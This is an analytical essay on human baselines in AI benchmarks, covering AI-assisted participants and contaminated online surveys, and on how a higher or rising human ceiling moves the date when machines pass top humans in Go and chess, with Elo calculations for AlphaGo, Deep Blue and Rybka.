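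*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant throughout. The benchmark's own agent did worse than the better of two people on most tasks. Because those people had AI help, the comparison can show whether a person with an assistant still has an advantage over an agent working alone, but not whether the agent has passed unaided people.

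### Keeping AI out of the baseline

People recruited online for a human baseline may use AI without the testers knowing. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran short surveys with 250 people in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10 per cent of responses on the recruitment site Prolific and over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, though they could not be certain who had used AI. Asking participants not to use AI may not prevent it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24 per cent of participants used AI after the researchers asked them not to.

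If 24 per cent of people hand a test to a model that scores 90, and the rest score 60 by themselves, the "human" average will be

0.76 × 60 + 0.24 × 90 ≈ 67

A machine that scores 65 would then seem worse than the average person when it is really better. The effect on a human ceiling is worse, because one person cheating is enough to make the model's own 90 the best "human" score.

Old data avoid this if they come from before people had chatbots. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on psychology experiments, takes 24 of its 31 human baselines directly from data that earlier researchers released. But the new test may not match the old one. In one task, the new images are probably easier than the original photographs, which makes the agents look better against the old human scores than they should.

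### What to state about a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report the number, qualifications and recruitment of human participants. It also asks for the conditions of the human test and any important differences from the AI test. Where people may have learned from AI, readers also need the date of the test and the participants' earlier experience with AI, because a ban on AI covers only the tools used during the test.

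Describing the human baseline takes a sentence or two. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his time, had trained for decades without a strong program when he played AlphaGo without help in March 2016. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player of 2026, had studied with Go programs for about nine years when he played KataGo that July. He also played without help, but he had a two-stone head start and far more time than the machine. Readers can tell from these details which of the five baselines each match used, but they couldn't tell from "the machine beat the human champion."

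## How far a rising human ceiling moves a crossing date

The choice between an older and a newer human ceiling matters most when machines are improving slowly as they reach human level. In Go, they were improving so quickly that raising the ceiling by 100 Elo points makes the crossing date only about a month later. In chess, raising it by 31 points, from Kasparov's record rating to Carlsen's, makes the crossing date eight to twelve months later.

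### Two formulas

Suppose the best machine is G points below the human ceiling and gains a points a year. If the ceiling doesn't change, the machine reaches it after G/a years. If the ceiling is d points higher, the machine has to gain G + d points, which takes (G + d)/a years. The crossing date therefore moves by

d / a

years. The size of the original gap drops out. If machines gain 50 points a year, a ceiling 25 points higher costs them half a year, whether they started 200 points behind or 2,000.

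This formula compares two fixed ceilings, such as two champions' records. If people keep improving by h points a year while the machine approaches, the gap shrinks by only a − h points a year and closes after

G / (a − h)

years. Take a gap of 200 points, machines that gain 50 points a year and people who gain 5. With a fixed ceiling the machine needs 200/50 = 4.0 years, and with a rising one 200/45 ≈ 4.4 years. People gain 22 points in those 4.4 years, and the machine takes 22/50 = 0.44 years, a little over five months, to make them up.

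| Human gain per year | Years until the machine crosses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 20 |
| 50 or more | Never |

A rising human ceiling delays the crossing date by much only when people improve nearly as fast as machines, and nothing suggests that human chess players ever came close to doing so. The highest human rating rose by 31 points in the 15 years from 1999 to 2014, or about 2 points a year, while programs gained 30 or more points a year. Ratings miss any improvement that all players share, but even a true human gain of 5 or 10 points a year would have been small compared with the machines' gain.

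Both formulas assume steady progress, but programs usually improve in jumps. Suppose a new program comes out every two years and is 100 points stronger than the last. If the ceiling rises by 31 points, the first program to pass the old level will usually pass the new one too, and the date won't change. But about 31% of the time, that program will land between the two levels, and the crossing will come two years later, with the next program. The delay in any single case is therefore either zero or two years, but the average is 0.31 × 2 = 0.62 years, the same as the formula gives (31/50).

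### Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) gave ratings for four versions of AlphaGo. The last column below divides each rating gain by the months between the versions' best-known results. These rates are approximate, because a program may have reached its strength some time before it played in public.

| Version | Result | Date | Rating | Gain per month |
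|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | January 2017 | 4,858 | 112 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | October 2017 | 5,185 | 36 |

Between Lee's match and Master's online games, AlphaGo gained 4,858 − 3,739 = 1,119 points in about ten months. A ceiling 100 points higher therefore moves the crossing date by

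100 / 112 ≈ 0.9 months

or about 27 days. The 17 points that younger professionals gained on older ones would move it by less than a week.

AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above Master, which predicts a score of 87 per cent against it. This is close to the 89 per cent Zero scored in a separate match with much longer thinking times. This agreement only shows that the rating scale works for games between two closely related programs.

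It is much less certain to work for games against people. The ratings come mainly from a tournament among programs, each with five seconds a move, and only a few matches connect those programs to human players. Two versions of one program may also play similarly and share weaknesses, so the newer version could beat the older one more often than its general improvement would suggest. In that case, a 1,119-point gap between programs would correspond to a smaller gap in games against people.

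Ratings also depend on which programs take part. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that changing the set of opponents could significantly shift the ratings of unchanged programs, and it warns against comparing such ratings across papers. An error in one program's rating can also carry over to another's. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), for example, DeepMind tied AlphaZero's Go rating to AlphaGo Lee's published rating.

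*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows how uncertain a program's rating on the human scale can be. The paper estimates a rating for a version of AlphaZero limited to 800 simulations a move. AlphaZero had never played a person, so the estimate depends on other players and programs to link it to the scale used for human professionals. Depending on the link, the rating was 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813. The top human at the time was rated 3,845. The lowest estimate would put this version of AlphaZero at about 300th in the world, and the highest would put it almost level with the best player.

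Master's games against professionals allow a rough check that uses no games between programs. If the professionals had had a 5 per cent chance in each game, they would have lost all 60 about one time in twenty. Their true chance was therefore probably lower than that, which puts Master at least

400 × log₁₀(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 510 points

above them. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. The difference is 270 points in ten months, or 27 a month. This is closer to a minimum than a best estimate, because a 60–0 score sets no upper limit on Master's lead. It is also uncertain, since Lee's match was only five games and Master's opponents were different people playing fast games online.

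| Basis for AlphaGo's progress | Points per month | Ceiling 50 points higher | 100 points higher | 300 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee to Master, ratings at face value | 112 | 2 weeks | 0.9 months | 2.7 months |
| Master to AlphaGo Zero, ratings at face value | 36 | 1.4 months | 2.8 months | 8 months |
| Games against people only | At least 27 | At most 1.9 months | At most 3.7 months | At most 11 months |

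Measuring strength in points of territory gives a similar result. DeepMind said that Master was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee. Two stones are worth about 17 points, so three are worth at least 25, or 2.5 a month over the ten months between the two versions. The average professional has gained perhaps one or two points a game since 2017. At 2.5 points a month, AlphaGo would have gained that much in 12 to 24 days. The best players may have gained more, and DeepMind's comparison comes from games between programs.

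Master's results limit how far a higher human ceiling can move the crossing date. If AlphaGo passed Lee in March 2016, a higher ceiling can push the crossing past January 2017 only if today's best player could have beaten Master. Grace already dates the crossing to 2017, so that year would change only if today's best player could also match AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero's training shows why a rising human ceiling matters so little to the crossing date in Go. The program started from random moves and was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Once DeepMind had a method this effective, gaining another hundred Elo points took hardly any time, so the crossing date depended mostly on when researchers found such a method.

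### Chess

Chess programs improved much more slowly. AI Impacts gives the best program's rating as 800 in 1957 and 2902 in 2006, an average gain of 43 points a year. The 1957 figure comes from a chart whose source AI Impacts could not find. Another chart shows a machine rated over 1000 in about 1950, which would lower the average to 34 points a year or slightly less. Between 2006 and 2020 the top rating rose to 3558, an average gain of 47 points a year.

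Decades-long averages may be a poor guide to the years around Deep Blue's win in 1997, when programs were getting close to the champions. Kramnik's two matches with Fritz give a rough estimate for part of that period. He drew the first, in 2002, and scored two points out of six in the second, in 2006. By the Elo formula, Fritz went from level with him to about 120 points ahead, or about 30 points a year. The matches were short, and Kramnik's own strength may have changed, but the estimate is close to the long-run figures.

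The table applies these rates to two changes in the ceiling. The first is the 31-point rise from Kasparov's record of 2851 to Carlsen's 2882. The second is the rise of roughly 80 points from Kasparov's rating when he lost to Deep Blue, about 2800, to Carlsen's record.

| Basis for the programs' progress | Points per year | Ceiling 31 points higher | Ceiling 80 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz against Kramnik, 2002–2006 | 30 | 12 months | 32 months |
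| Average from 1950 to 2006 | 34 | 11 months | 28 months |
| Average from 1957 to 2006 | 43 | 9 months | 22 months |
| Average from 2006 to 2020 | 47 | 8 months | 20 months |

The 31 points are the difference between Carlsen's and Kasparov's record ratings, which can't measure how much better Carlsen played. Ismail's study of mistakes in elite games suggests a difference of about 35 points, which would give nearly the same dates. The much larger gains that Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimate for club players don't belong in this calculation, because only the best player sets the ceiling.

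Replacing Kasparov's record rating of 2851 with Carlsen's 2882 doesn't change the crossing date, because Rybka's rating of 2902 was above both. If Rybka had been rated 2870, it would have passed Kasparov's record but not Carlsen's, so a baseline of 2882 would have delayed the crossing until a stronger program appeared.

Deep Blue may be a case where a higher human baseline delays the crossing by longer than the formula predicts. Its winning score against Kasparov in 1997 corresponds to a lead of just under 60 points, which would put it at about 2860, above Kasparov's 2800 but below Carlsen's 2882. Someone who dates the crossing to that match would therefore have to reject Deep Blue after switching to Carlsen's record. IBM didn't develop it further, and the next candidate in AI Impacts' account is Rybka, nine years later. The formula gives a delay of only two or three years for the 80-point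 difference between Kasparov and Carlsen, because it assumes that somebody keeps improving the machine.

A single game could reverse this. If Kasparov had lost one of the games he drew, Deep Blue would have won 4–2 and its implied rating would have been about 2920, above Carlsen's record. The nine years therefore reflect the weakness of a six-game match as evidence more than any improvement in human chess.

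### The whole climb and the last stretch

All these shifts are small compared with the time machines took to get from beginner to champion. AI Impacts counts about 49 years for chess. Nine months is 1.5 per cent of that, and the 32 months in the table is about 5 per cent. In Go, Grace counts more than 30 years from beginner to superhuman level, and a month is about 0.3 per cent of 30 years.

The ceiling matters more when measuring how long machines spent among the strongest players. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500, which is 351 points below Kasparov's record, so the extra 31 points make that stretch 9 per cent longer. If the stretch starts at 2700, the level of the world's elite, it covers only 151 points, and the same 31 points make it 21 per cent longer. Machines gaining 43 points a year would then take about four years and three months to cover it, instead of three and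 a half years.

These percentages don't depend on how fast machines improve, as long as their pace is constant over the stretch. If machines slow down near the top, the last few points take up a larger share of the time.

Go programs covered the last stretch to superhuman play very quickly. A chart from DeepMind (2017) rates Crazy Stone, one of the best programs before AlphaGo, at about 1900, more than 1,200 points below AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo beat Lee only five months after it beat Fan. A delay of 27 days is nearly a fifth of that time, but it would hardly have affected anyone preparing for superhuman Go.

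A higher human ceiling can move the crossing date much further in a task where machines have almost stopped improving. If programs gain 5 points a year and people have just gained 50, the crossing comes ten years later. For other tasks, the formula should therefore use the machines' rate of improvement near the human ceiling, since their average rate over the whole period could be far too high.

### Hindsight and real delay

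Learning from AI can affect a crossing date in two ways, which people often confuse. It can make the best player stronger before machines catch up, which delays the crossing itself. It can also make a later player stronger, and someone who judges an old machine against that player will date the crossing later, although nothing about the past has changed.

Go professionals couldn't learn from superhuman programs before those programs existed, so what they learned couldn't have delayed the first one. Since Choi and colleagues found no improvement from the weaker Crazy Stone either, the real delay in Go was probably close to zero. All the shifts in the Go table above are changes made in hindsight to the recorded crossing date, by including what people learned later in the human ceiling.

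Carlsen's record is also a matter of hindsight, since he set it eight years after Rybka passed Kasparov's.

Chess also had weaker machines that people could learn from before the crossing, so this learning may have delayed it. Kasparov was already relying on computers to prepare in 1995, and he reached a rating of 2851 four years later. If computers had raised his strength by the 11 points that Gaessler and Piezunka found for the average tournament player, they would have delayed the crossing by about three months (11/43 years). If they had raised it by 35 points, the whole estimated difference between Kasparov and Carlsen, the delay would have been about ten months.

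The lower figure seems more plausible because the champions were still stronger than their computers and used them mainly to check analysis. But a champion who used a computer every day may have gained more than the average player.

Better human play could also have made the crossing happen earlier, because developers used human knowledge to build the machines. Experts helped write the formulas in older chess programs, and AlphaGo Lee's training started from the moves of strong human players. If computers helped those people understand the game better, that understanding could have helped improve the next program. The size of this effect is unknown. In Go it can't have mattered for long, since AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and became stronger than the versions that had used them.

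### Can a crossing reopen?

A program that nobody updates stays at the same strength, while people can keep improving. If it leads the best human by L points and the human ceiling rises by h points a year, people catch up after L/h years. AlphaGo's lead over Lee, estimated from the match score, was about 240 points. To reach that version's level by 2026, the human ceiling would have had to rise by 24 points a year for ten years.

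Even if people have overtaken one old program, they clearly have not overtaken machines in general. In January 2019, Shin Jin-seo, then 18, lost to HanDol, a program from the Korean company NHN, although he had been studying with a Go program for about two years. Aju News quotes him as saying that his generation would find it "a little difficult" to win even if they worked hard.

Shin's two wins in 2026 were impressive, but he received a two-stone handicap. According to 观察者网, the newspaper Chosun Ilbo noted that KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly in earlier games with the same handicap. 羊城晚报 says that strong players facing a program can hope to keep their head start only if they avoid fights. Go Magic says that people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms.

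It is much harder to say whether Shin would beat the AlphaGo of March 2016, though the published ratings seem to favour him. *truth from zero* (December 2017) put AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 more than 1,500 points above the best human's, which must therefore have been below 3,685 and so lower than AlphaGo Lee's 3,739. By the time of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the top human rating had reached 3,845, 106 points above AlphaGo Lee's. By the Elo formula, a player with that lead would score about 65 per cent.

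This is weak evidence. A higher top human rating may mean only a larger lead over other professionals. The three estimates for AlphaZero also differ by more than 600 points depending on how researchers joined the rating scales, so the true lead could easily be larger or smaller than 106 points.

The contest looks closer when measured by handicaps. Shin won two of three games against KataGo with two stones, but he also had far more time. With equal time he might need three stones, since professionals reportedly lose about 90 per cent of their two-stone games against FineArt. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Lee three stones weaker than Master. If Shin does need three stones, and KataGo is about as strong as Master was, then Shin and AlphaGo Lee would be roughly equal.

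That estimate could be wrong in either direction. KataGo may be stronger than Master was, in which case AlphaGo Lee would be more than three stones weaker than KataGo, which would favour Shin. Or the three-stone gap between the two versions of AlphaGo may exaggerate how much weaker AlphaGo Lee was against people, which would favour the program. Lee Sedol also beat AlphaGo Lee once without today's knowledge, and a modern professional could study its published games for weaknesses. A match between Shin and the 2016 version would probably not be one-sided, but the evidence doesn't show who would win.

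Even if Shin did win, Go programs as a group would still be ahead of the best human players, because newer programs have improved more than people have.

The amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo in 2023 by exploiting a blind spot in the program. He hadn't become better at Go in general, so his success doesn't show that humans had caught up with AI again. KataGo's developers have since trained it on such positions.

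In chess, the 2006 version of Rybka led the highest human rating by 51 points, and Carlsen's record later cut that lead to 20, although his rating and Rybka's come from different lists. If Carlsen at his best was 20 points weaker than Rybka, he would have scored about 47 per cent against it. But the programs available by then were much stronger, because chess engines, improving at 47 points a year, had gained about 375 points in the eight years it took the human record to rise by 31.
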